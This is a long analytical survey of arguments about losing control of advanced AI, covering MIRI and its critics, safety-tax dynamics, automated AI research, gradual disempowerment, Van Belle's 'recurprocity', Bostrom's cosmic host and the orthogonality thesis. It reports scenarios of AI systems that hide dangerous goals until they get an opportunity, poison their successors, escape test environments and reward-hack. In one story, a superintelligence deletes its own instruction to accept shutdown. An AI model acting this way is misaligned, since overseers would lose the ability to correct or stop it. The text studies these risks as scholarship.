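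That is a good reply to the fear of a clumsy system, but it does not deal with a system that passes every test because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and they think developers have the advantage because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI to look for it. MIRI answers that developers who reject systems with visibly dangerous thoughts may end up with systems whose dangerous thoughts are hidden. The dispute is partly about whether detection will improve faster than concealment, and nobody has been able to measure that in a system cleverer than its examiners.

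The two sides can cite the same example about goals. Developers trained a program to race boats by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets and never finishing the race. MIRI could say that the program had acquired the wrong goal, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it was useless at racing. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. MIRI's argument depends on a system being both badly wrong about what its makers want and extremely good at getting what it pursues instead.

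Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. But astronomers could measure the asteroid from a safe distance, and MIRI argues that nobody can test for catastrophic misalignment that way.

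MIRI's premises limit what could count as evidence against its case, because a patient, disloyal system would also behave well. The best counterevidence would be a method that identifies a system's goals from its internals and correctly predicts, for one new model after another, what the model does when it has a real chance to evade control. It would also be some evidence against MIRI's case if systems completed months-long projects and still accepted interruption when they seemed to believe that nobody was watching, since MIRI expects resistance to come with the ability to do long tasks. If AI took many years to advance from human ability to superintelligence, developers would get many tries of gradually increasing difficulty, and no single try would have to succeed.

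### A peak in the middle

The post *AI safety tax dynamics* places the greatest danger at the point where AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. The safety tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in building a system safely. If a company could train a system in ten months but needs thirteen to train an equally capable one that it can trust, the tax is three months. A company with only a two-month lead over a reckless rival would lose its lead by taking the extra three months. The danger is therefore greatest where the tax most exceeds what developers are able or willing to accept.

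The safety tax, meaning the extra effort needed to make an AI system safe, might rise and then fall as systems become more capable. A weak system takes little effort to make safe because people can check its work and survive its mistakes. The effort rises steeply once a system can do great harm and nobody can follow its reasoning. Later it could fall again, because AI systems that people had good reason to trust would by then do most of the safety research and check their successors. A civilisation that already had the help of moderately superintelligent systems might need fairly little extra effort to build a vastly superintelligent one safely.

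MIRI would not accept the second half of this story, because it thinks plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI are unsound. If the systems at the peak are subtly untrustworthy, so is their safety research. The tax might then appear to fall because the systems reported that their successors were safe, even though nobody was doing the work needed to make them safe.

The claim of a peak would be hard to defend if the effort needed to make systems safe kept rising with every generation after AI had become moderately superintelligent, or if it were already falling while people still did most of the checking. Developers could help settle this by publishing how much time and computing power they spend on safety for each model. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 was one publicly visible example of time spent on safety.

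### Oversight when AI does the research

Developers can accept a safety tax only if they notice that something needs fixing and have time to fix it. Chan and colleagues describe how automated AI research could prevent both. Once AI systems are as good at this research as human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could use its existing computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

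Whether progress would then accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, or r. In a simple version of the model, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, a doubling in efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.5 that factor is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows. With r = 1 the pace is constant. With r = 1.5 the factor is about 0.79, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

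Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration.

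Chan and colleagues warn that during such an acceleration a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. An AI system that trains the next cyber-defence system might pass on its own tendency to hide intrusions, and the engineers who could have noticed would no longer be reading the training data. A capable system might also escape its test environment and keep running on computers that its developer does not control. Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI systems have already become harder to oversee.

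Repairing damage could also take longer than causing it. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Attack and defence might keep pace in computer security, because AI can do most of the work on both sides.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given time. They also acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research. They would have much less reason to worry about the pace if the companies' own figures showed r to be well below 1. To test the worry about oversight, a company could plant known faults in an automated research project and count how many its reviewers find. People would be keeping up if the reviewers found as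 many as before while AI took over more of the work.

### How control could drain away

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe a danger that requires neither a rebellious superintelligence nor a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But these systems have also always needed people to run them, and Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence may matter more than voting.

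States have needed workers to tax, officials to run offices and soldiers to fight, so even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects had reason to educate them and to avoid provoking a revolt. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives on something like oil revenue. Its government depends less on taxing its citizens and so has less need to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police could still hold elections, but it would depend on its citizens even less than a rentier state does, because it would not need human guards.

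Something similar could happen in the economy. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Shops sell coffee because people have wages to spend on it. If AI does the work, the wages disappear, and unless somebody redistributes the profits, businesses will produce less and less for ordinary people. In the milder version, people live well but have little say in what the economy does. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford necessities.

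Attempts to fix one system can weaken people's influence over another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments make up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for everything, and it needs very little from them. If the government regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more power over what they read. Some people could exploit this position to take over, but Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it.

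Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička thinks the greatest upheaval may come before advanced AI does, because people act on what they expect it to bring. Customers who wrongly believe their bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and a society that expects to become powerless could act just as drastically.

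Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that the same pressures weaken every institution through which people might resist. Their reply is more convincing late in the process than early on, when most people still have jobs they can refuse to do. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the outcome could still be dangerous. For example, a government frightened by riots against AI might automate its police sooner.

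Kulveit and his co-authors propose measurements that could also show them to be wrong. These include the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. If AI did more and more of the work for many years while governments remained just as responsive to citizens they no longer needed, the authors would be wrong about the mechanism. Norway offers a little evidence of this kind, since it was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but the comparison is limited because oil never replaced its workers.

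### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think control can stay with people and organisations, so on their view there is no separate period of human control with a dangerous end. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are normal technology in their sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" misleads people about control, because what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, they are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who are using it, and doubt it will be meaningfully more capable than those people in most work. Chess is an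 exception, because speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis, people would lose control only if growing capability gave AI systems power and the systems then used that power against human interests. MIRI thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence from gaining power, so the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to keep AI systems from gaining power. For example, a system that can plan a perfect bank robbery still can't carry it out without access to the bank.

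Engineers can already control AI programs by giving them only the access their tasks require, installing circuit breakers that stop them when they cross a safety threshold, and making their actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action would work, because the person would either start approving actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful competitor. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and watching how it does it.

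All this requires organisations to keep withholding power from their machines even when a rival gives its own machines more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation has ended such races before, for example in meatpacking and aviation. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and leads on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so it doesn't cover Gawdat's missiles or the general with his automated army, where the pressure to hand over power is greatest and regulators have the least influence.

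They also argue that people will have time to adapt. Electric power stations had been running for nearly forty years before productivity gains became clear, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

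AI companies have adopted their own products much faster. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and writing code is only part of research. Fast adoption still matters more for control in the AI industry than in almost any other, because the industry's next product is a more capable AI system.

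In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledges that their community was the first that had to adapt. He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but a company could lose control of a system that nobody outside the company had ever used.

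Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 arguing from early evidence in two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Chan and colleagues agree that today's systems still fail at some research tasks, but mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. If those are correct, Narayanan's condition could be met long before most other industries finish adopting the AI they already have.

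The journalist Derek Thompson discusses the question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he agrees with them about slow effects on employment but not about safety. He worries that dangerous abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect, and he thinks governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but for misuse they argue instead that society can make itself hard to attack. They add that governments that neglect this ordinary work may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

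Other critics object to the word "normal". In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal, even if it takes decades. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the labour market but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both critics could be right without people losing control, because people can still direct a technology that profoundly changes their society.

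Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions whose failure would count against their view. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system that regularly persuaded bank employees to empty the vault, and did so far better than human fraudsters, would refute the second prediction. One that raised a lot of money for charity would not, because people often give willingly. Rapid adoption of AI in dangerous work would also count against their view, and they call the adoption rate a key thing to watch. Evidence from many fields that AI does better alone than with human partners, as it does in chess, would weaken their view too, because organisations would then have a reason to remove the people who were supposed to be in control.

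## The view that advanced systems will judge their makers

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town considers how a sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI), one that can feel as well as think, might evaluate humanity. MIRI and its critics debate a different question, which is what AI would do to people who could no longer control it. Most researchers in AI ethics study how to build and use AI in human society, and a smaller number examine what rights humans should give sentient machines. Van Belle argues that people are already shaping ASI's opinion of them by how they behave and how they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), the less advanced AI that he expects to come first.

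### Aliens due in 2040

Van Belle asks readers to imagine that alien spaceships will reach Earth in 2040. The aliens are far superior to humans, and they have intercepted every news and entertainment broadcast and scanned the whole internet. He asks whether people would go on fighting wars and broadcasting them, or try to become better before the aliens arrived. He also asks whether people would hope for aliens from a long line of warlike cultures expert at psychological manipulation, or from a compassionate civilisation that helps others and explores the universe in search of knowledge.

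The second question is practical because people can choose how to build AI, though not which aliens arrive. Van Belle puts the chance of an alien arrival in the near future below 1%, and the chance that sentient AI will bring about a nearly identical situation within a few decades at 20% to 80%.

He assumes that a sentient superintelligence would hold moral beliefs and act on them. This would take more than knowing what humans believe, since a chatbot can explain why cruelty is wrong without caring about it. He doesn't assume that more intelligent or more sentient beings are more moral, which is a separate dispute. He also expects a superintelligence's moral code to develop, perhaps far from where its developers started it. Even AI built for war could in principle give rise to something morally enlightened.

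### Eight principles and a scorecard

Van Belle proposes eight principles that such a system might hold, and gives his confidence in each.

| Principle | What it claims | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recurprocity | A being can hope that its superiors will treat it roughly as it treats its inferiors | High |
| Increasing morality | More sentient beings may be more compassionate, fair and forgiving | Low |
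| Increasing moral acuity | More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions, for instance between one person and all of humanity | High |
| Increasing diversity | Superior minds differ more in their morals than humans do, so the good ones may be better and the evil ones worse | High |
| Insurance | Superior minds preserve other species in case these have qualities that would otherwise be lost | High |
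| Precaution | It is better to protect a being that may not be sentient than to risk making it suffer | High |
| Bloodline | Beings favour their own parents and offspring | Low |
| Gradualism | Beings give less sentient species fewer rights and resources than their own | High |

He says no empirical evidence supports these principles and calls his confidence levels subjective and tentative, so "high" means only that he finds a principle plausible.

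The six principles Van Belle rates high would not all help humans. Under gradualism, which he also calls speciesism, the system would put its own needs first, and the diversity principle allows for a superintelligence more malicious than anyone can imagine. Precaution and insurance would protect humans however badly they had behaved. His example of precaution is a 2022 British law that protects lobsters and octopuses, which did not have to earn protection. Human conduct seems to matter only under acuity and recurprocity. Acuity means only that the system would notice differences between people, and it might not act on them.

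Van Belle thinks a superintelligence might also ask how much humans had helped to bring it into existence, and he draws up a sample scorecard. Humanity gets three pluses for financial investment, two for building the data, networks and hardware, two for beneficial uses of AI, and one for open-source research. It gets one minus each for the moral quality of its training data, how little it reflects philosophically on the future, and the purposes of its AI systems. The scorecard also covers diversity of design, sustainability, governance, and malicious uses such as war and fake news.

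The highest mark therefore goes to the money, much of which comes from the race that Gawdat blames for the coming dystopia. It's also unclear why the system should credit humans for its existence, since Van Belle rates the bloodline principle low and says humans will probably have no moral privilege as its designers. He adds that a fuller scorecard would include how people treat one another, other species and the environment.

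A bad score need not lead to punishment. Van Belle considers revenge a very human way of thinking, because punishment achieves nothing by itself. He sees no obvious reason for a sane superintelligence to kill people who do not threaten it, and is more concerned with the rights, protection and resources it might grant them. He imagines a playpark or Garden of Eden for all humans, "or at least all 'good' humans". If only the "good" were admitted, the judgement would have serious consequences for everyone else.

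### Four ways human conduct could matter

Suppose the engineers who run a ministry's cyber-defence system wipe the system's memory every night. Years later, an AI system that nobody can overrule reads about this in the logs. This could affect how it treats people in at least four ways.

An advanced system might reach a moral verdict, the only one of the four ways of judging that is a judgement in the ordinary sense. To do so, it would have to think the wiping was wrong, blame the engineers and treat them differently as a result. It might instead excuse them because they could not have known whether the wiped system could suffer, or blame them but take no action, as people often do when they disapprove of a neighbour. It would also have to decide whether the blame extended to a nurse in the same city who had never heard of the system.

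In *Superintelligence and ethics*, David Wood (2024) illustrates such a judgment with a story about Eve, an anthropologist living among an isolated tribe whose elders demand her son as a human sacrifice. She rejects their moral code and may call the police. Wood then imagines a superintelligence, Asimov, that reads the internet and finds that humans claim to respect conscious life but eat animals and switch off AI systems without qualms. When Asimov learns that humans are about to switch it off too, it condemns the rule allowing this as barbaric and deletes its own instruction to accept shutdown.

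A system's verdict on humanity matters only if a better human record would have changed how the system acted. In the story, Asimov would have had the same reason to delete the instruction if humans had all been vegetarians and pacifists, because a shutdown would still have ended its existence. Wood himself warns that reasons unrelated to morality might outweigh the moral ones. For example, humans could build a rival superintelligence, and computers run better in freezing temperatures than people do.

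A system could also imitate people without judging them. It might learn from the logs that whoever is in charge erases the weaker party when convenient, and do the same once it is in charge. It would not need moral beliefs to do this, but human examples would have to shape its behaviour, and it would have to apply them to its own position as the stronger party.

Some of Van Belle's practical advice seems to work through training in this way. He wants developers to keep hateful and violent material to the minimum that a worldly-wise system needs, and to reward success instead of punishing failure. Leaving a massacre out of the training data should help if the danger is that the system will imitate it. But it may not help if the danger is that the system will judge its makers morally, because a superintelligence could find out about the massacre later and also object to the attempt to hide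 it.

Bargaining does not depend on morality or imitation. A system's engineers might offer to preserve its memories in return for honest work now and protection later. Each side would have to believe the other's promises, and the system would have to know who had kept theirs. It would also need a reason to repay people who had nothing left to offer it. That condition is the hardest to meet after a handover, so bargains are more promising while people still have some control.

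Turchin's *Message to any future AI* tries to give an AI a reason not to exterminate humanity, appealing to its self-interest rather than its conscience. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such appeals usually rely on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is living in a simulation, whether other powerful AI systems exist, or whether humans have laid traps for it. The post expresses doubt that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would stay ignorant of these things.

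An AI system keeping a bargain would also reward different people than one judging them morally. Under a bargain, a dictator who kept his promises to the system could do better than a kind person who had made it none.

Finally, the system might treat people well because it worried about how a more powerful successor would treat it. This is the idea behind recurprocity. It depends on the system having something to lose, on a successor that the system cannot fully control, and on that successor caring how the earlier system had treated humans.

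### What a superior mind might care about

If the system did reach a moral verdict, it might use standards that humans would not recognise. The philosopher Tim Mulgan considers this possibility in *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay for Oxford University Press. He contrasts two views named after the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, as he describes it, learning more about the world may show someone how to satisfy her desires but should not change them. On the Kantian view, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

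Most popular writing about superintelligence sides with Hume, and Mulgan understands why. A superintelligence could develop from a program that makes paperclips, trades shares or keeps lonely people company, and it seems ridiculous to expect them all to have the same goals. But he thinks a system could be reliably friendly to humans only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships that can go well or badly. Such a system would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

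Mulgan argues that any rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps it achieve its goals. A superintelligence trying to understand the whole universe might discover a god or a cosmic purpose, and might then abandon its earlier goals. Mulgan calls it illicitly anthropocentric to assume that this would be good for people, since humans might matter very little to such a god. A system designed to be friendly could then reluctantly set people aside for a higher purpose, leaving them worse off than if they had never tried to make it friendly.

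If a superintelligence were devoted to a purpose in which humans play no part, its opinion of human conduct would hardly matter. Judging humans would at least imply that they were worth judging, and such a system might take their land without considering their conduct at all.

The human record could matter even if Hume is right. A reader named Joe objected in a comment on the essay that Hume does let knowledge change some desires, since someone who wants to drink a glass of what they think is gin will stop wanting it when they learn it is petrol. Similarly, a system that wanted to cooperate with reliable partners might stop cooperating with humans after reading how often they had broken treaties, without changing its final goal or judging them morally.

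### Why would a successor care?

Van Belle coined the word "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity", for the idea that the first superintelligence treats humans well in the hope that its more capable successor will treat it well.

Kindness to humans can be worthwhile for system 1 even if it has little chance of leading system 2 to be kind in turn. Suppose that to be kind, system 1 must give up an amount c of whatever it values, and that good treatment by system 2 is worth v more to system 1 than bad treatment. Let q be the probability that system 2 will ever exist, and d the amount by which kindness to humans raises the probability that system 2 will be kind in turn. Kindness is worthwhile if q × d × v is greater than c. With c = 1, v = 1,000 and q = 0.5, this is true as long as d is above 0.002. Van Belle expects c to be small because a sufficiently advanced system would probably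 have to give up very little to keep humans happy.

But v could be zero. A system that wanted only paperclips would not mind if its successor scrapped it, as long as the successor made more paperclips. And d could be negative if system 2 wanted the resources that system 1 had used on humans and held that use against it.

System 2 might have several reasons to care how system 1 had treated humans. It might care about the humans and punish system 1 for hurting them, but then it would be passing a moral verdict, and all the conditions for such a verdict would have to be met. It might treat the record as evidence of system 1's character, as an employer might avoid an applicant who is rude to waiters. But system 1 would now be the weaker party, and how it had treated weaker beings would be little evidence of how it would treat a stronger one. Or system 2 might want to set an example for system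 3.

This last motive makes the chain work like a pension scheme, in which each generation of workers pays for the one before and expects the next to pay for it. If one generation knew it was the last, it would have no selfish reason to pay. The generation before it could foresee this and would stop paying too, and so on back to the first. Likewise, if system 3 knows it will never have a successor, it lacks this motive to be kind to system 2. System 2 then gains nothing by being kind to system 1, and system 1 gains nothing by being kind to humans.

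The scheme can survive if nobody knows which generation will be the last, and a superintelligence might never be sure that nothing more capable could appear. But a custom of discarding predecessors would be equally stable, because a system that expects its successor to discard it anyway gains nothing by sparing its own predecessor. Van Belle notes that recurprocity is a special case of the Golden Rule, which many religions teach. However, those religions developed among people who could help and hurt one another, whereas humans could do neither to a superintelligence that had truly escaped their control.

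If the chain did hold, it would give system 1 a reason to overlook much of what humans have done. Suppose humans are cruel to chickens and system 1 treats humans the same way. System 2 might regard this as just punishment, but it might also see only a powerful system that was cruel to weaker beings. It is therefore safer for system 1 to be kind to humans, whatever they did to the chickens. This fits Van Belle's other name for the principle, "strategic magnanimity". Human cruelty would count against humans only if the systems followed a harsher rule, that every being deserves the treatment it gave weaker beings, and if each system could trust the next to tell punishment from cruelty.

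### If system 1 can design system 2

If system 1 builds system 2 itself, it can try to make its successor loyal instead of waiting to see what it is like. *Successor alignment*, by the forum contributors elifland and niplav, defines this as the problem an AI system must solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to itself.

Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system would find this about as hard as humans do. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines a paperclip-making system that builds a more powerful one to collect steel. The new system starts to dismantle the hardware on which its maker runs. Giving the successor a copy of the maker's own goal may not help. If the paperclip system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, an exact copy of the goal will give the successor credit only for its own, and it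 will treat its maker as a competitor for wire. (Salib adds that readers can take his talk of what an AI system wants or fears as a metaphor for how it behaves.)

Salib argues that a system's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. He thinks a system of roughly human ability would recognise the danger before it knew how to remove it, and so would prefer to wait to improve itself. He predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time at about that level, at least if AI systems get to decide.

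If system 1 can align its successor, it doesn't need the successor's goodwill. If it knows that it cannot, refusing to build the successor is much safer than building it and hoping that kindness to humans will count. If it doesn't recognise the danger, it will take no precautions. Recurprocity therefore matters mainly when someone else, such as a rival AI system or a human developer, is going to build system 2 and system 1 cannot stop them. Salib thinks even this is less likely than it sounds, because AI systems might find it easier than humans do to cooperate to avoid an arms race.

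*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. They might do so by rewriting themselves, which would leave no separate system 1 for system 2 to reward. System 1 also could not count on being restored. Salib notes in a shorter version of his paper that if a system's goals changed as it improved, the new version would want to keep its new goals and would not want to revert to the original.

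### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) argues in his draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", a superior power that no AI system could design. It consists of one or more entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. Its members could be advanced alien civilisations, gods, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or superintelligences that humans will create.

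Bostrom thinks the host may have norms, and that people would have reasons to respect them. One is prudence, since the host might later treat people according to whether they had respected its norms. The others are moral. A visitor to someone's house may have a duty to follow the house rules even if they seem odd. The host would also know far more than humans about almost everything, so it might know more about morality as well. Bostrom therefore wants people to build superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms.

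Van Belle and Bostrom both ask people to consider a superior mind when they act. Van Belle's judge is a future product of human work, while Bostrom's host may already exist. Bostrom's host helps address the weakest parts of recurprocity. System 1 can design its successor, but not whoever may be running the simulation it lives in. The last superintelligence on Earth would have no successor to worry about, but it could still suspect that something more powerful was watching.

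The host would still have to care about how stronger beings treat weaker ones, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does. He warns that focusing only on the welfare of humans and other earthly beings may be objectionable and unwise. A superintelligence that took the host seriously might conclude that it should spend less on humans. Bostrom also suspects that the host wants humanity to build superintelligence and would dislike delays that greatly raised the chance of humanity never building it. Van Belle's scorecard is similar in that humans earn credit on it for helping to bring superintelligence about.

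Recurprocity also relies on the sort of calculation that Bostrom thinks the host might dislike. He suggests that the host may examine how people reached a decision as well as what they decided, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". System 1 might then get little credit for being kind to humans as a bet on its own future.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out what Bostrom's argument requires. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational in some recognisable way, and some of them would have to coordinate over enormous distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences would have to give humans a moral or prudential reason to comply, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. Each step depends on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations might equally well hide, stop expanding, or have no interest in what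 happens elsewhere. And if one civilisation could impose its will on everyone at almost no cost, that would be domination on the paper's account, because a norm depends on several parties that expect one another to comply.

The post also considers whether humans could use their role as creators to bargain with a superintelligence. They would build it to follow cosmic norms, and in exchange it would preserve them, which would take very few resources on a cosmic scale. For this to work, the superintelligence would have to treat its own conduct towards its creators as evidence of how similar systems elsewhere treat theirs, be uncertain enough for that evidence to matter, and care strongly about norms that apply across the universe. The author calls this part of the post half-baked.

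The author has also run early tests on language models. The models received principles that put the chance that a cosmic host exists at either 10% or 90%. They then faced 30 moral dilemmas in which they could favour human welfare, less suffering or the host. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, while Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to side with the host when given the 90% principles. The author suspects that these leanings come from training, though they may also be artefacts of the long prompts. If they do come from training, how a system judges humanity may depend more on which company made it than on anything humanity has done.

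## Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

Gawdat wants AI to take over from generals because he believes superior intelligence is altruistic. Van Belle has little confidence that more sentient minds are kinder, but the judgement he describes still requires a system that holds moral beliefs and acts on them. If greater intelligence brings better morals, a handover might rescue people from bad rulers, and a superintelligence might well judge humanity and treat people accordingly. Otherwise, it could know everything humans have ever done and attach no importance to it.

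### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

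Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. *"Superintelligence" as Caricature* (2026), a conference paper, argues that a better word for this is Aristotle's "cleverness", the ability to reach whatever goal one happens to have. Bostrom can accept that cleverness falls short of full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

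Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that could outwit all of humanity would seem to need general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is sensible. The orthogonality thesis concerns only the narrower, instrumental kind. Defenders can answer that instrumental intelligence is enough for both steps of the argument, since an army can lose to an enemy that plans well in pursuit of an absurd aim.

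The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that a bad superintelligence is likely. Bostrom warns that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. A commenter on the post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* makes a similar but more hopeful point. He or she accepts the thesis in principle but calls its practical version false, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier for humans to build than others. Good values might be among the easier goals to build. Bostrom thought a goal like counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values, but he wrote that before developers trained AI on enormous amounts of human writing.

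### How moral knowledge could change a mind

Someone who expects superintelligence to be good can argue that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find them, and that finding them would move it to act. This argument assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral realism with mathematics, where a human, an AI system and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all get the same result. Even if moral realism is true, she sees only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree, because how anyone discovers moral truths is an open question.

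It is much less clear how to check a moral intuition than a mathematical proof. According to the blog post *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem for the most popular version of moral realism, which places moral truths outside nature. On this view, people can only guess at those truths from intuitions that nature gave them. A superintelligence could make those intuitions far more consistent, but it would need some further connection to the moral truths to know whether the intuitions were right.

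The step from moral knowledge to action depends on motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least some motivation to act on it. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong must be at least slightly reluctant to steal, while externalists think that someone could sincerely make the same judgement and feel no reluctance. Even if internalism is true, the motivation may be too weak to matter, so a thief may feel guilty and still steal. Sekatskaya likewise distinguishes obligation from compulsion, since people can break moral laws but not physical ones.

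Bostrom gives several reasons why the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have a stronger desire that overrides those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire them, or be built so differently from us that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. It might also lack some faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, replies that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. The disagreement is then about whether a system could master physics, economics and human psychology and still miss the moral facts. Bostrom only needs to show that this is possible, but a government deciding whether to hand over its army would need to know how likely it is.

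Philosophers who specialise in these questions disagree about the views this argument depends on. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of those who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% favoured internalism, while 45% favoured externalism. On those figures alone, between 7% and 41% held both realism and internalism. The true share is probably well below the maximum, because realists seem more likely than others to be externalists.

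### Hendrycks's three premises

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety starts from the observation that people have become more altruistic as their societies advanced. The philosopher Peter Singer described how people extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races. AI might continue in the same direction. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks this is possible, but says that anyone who relies on it has to be confident of all three of these premises:

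1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true moral claims are good for humans if AI systems apply them.
3. AI systems that know about morality will base their decisions on it rather than on something else.

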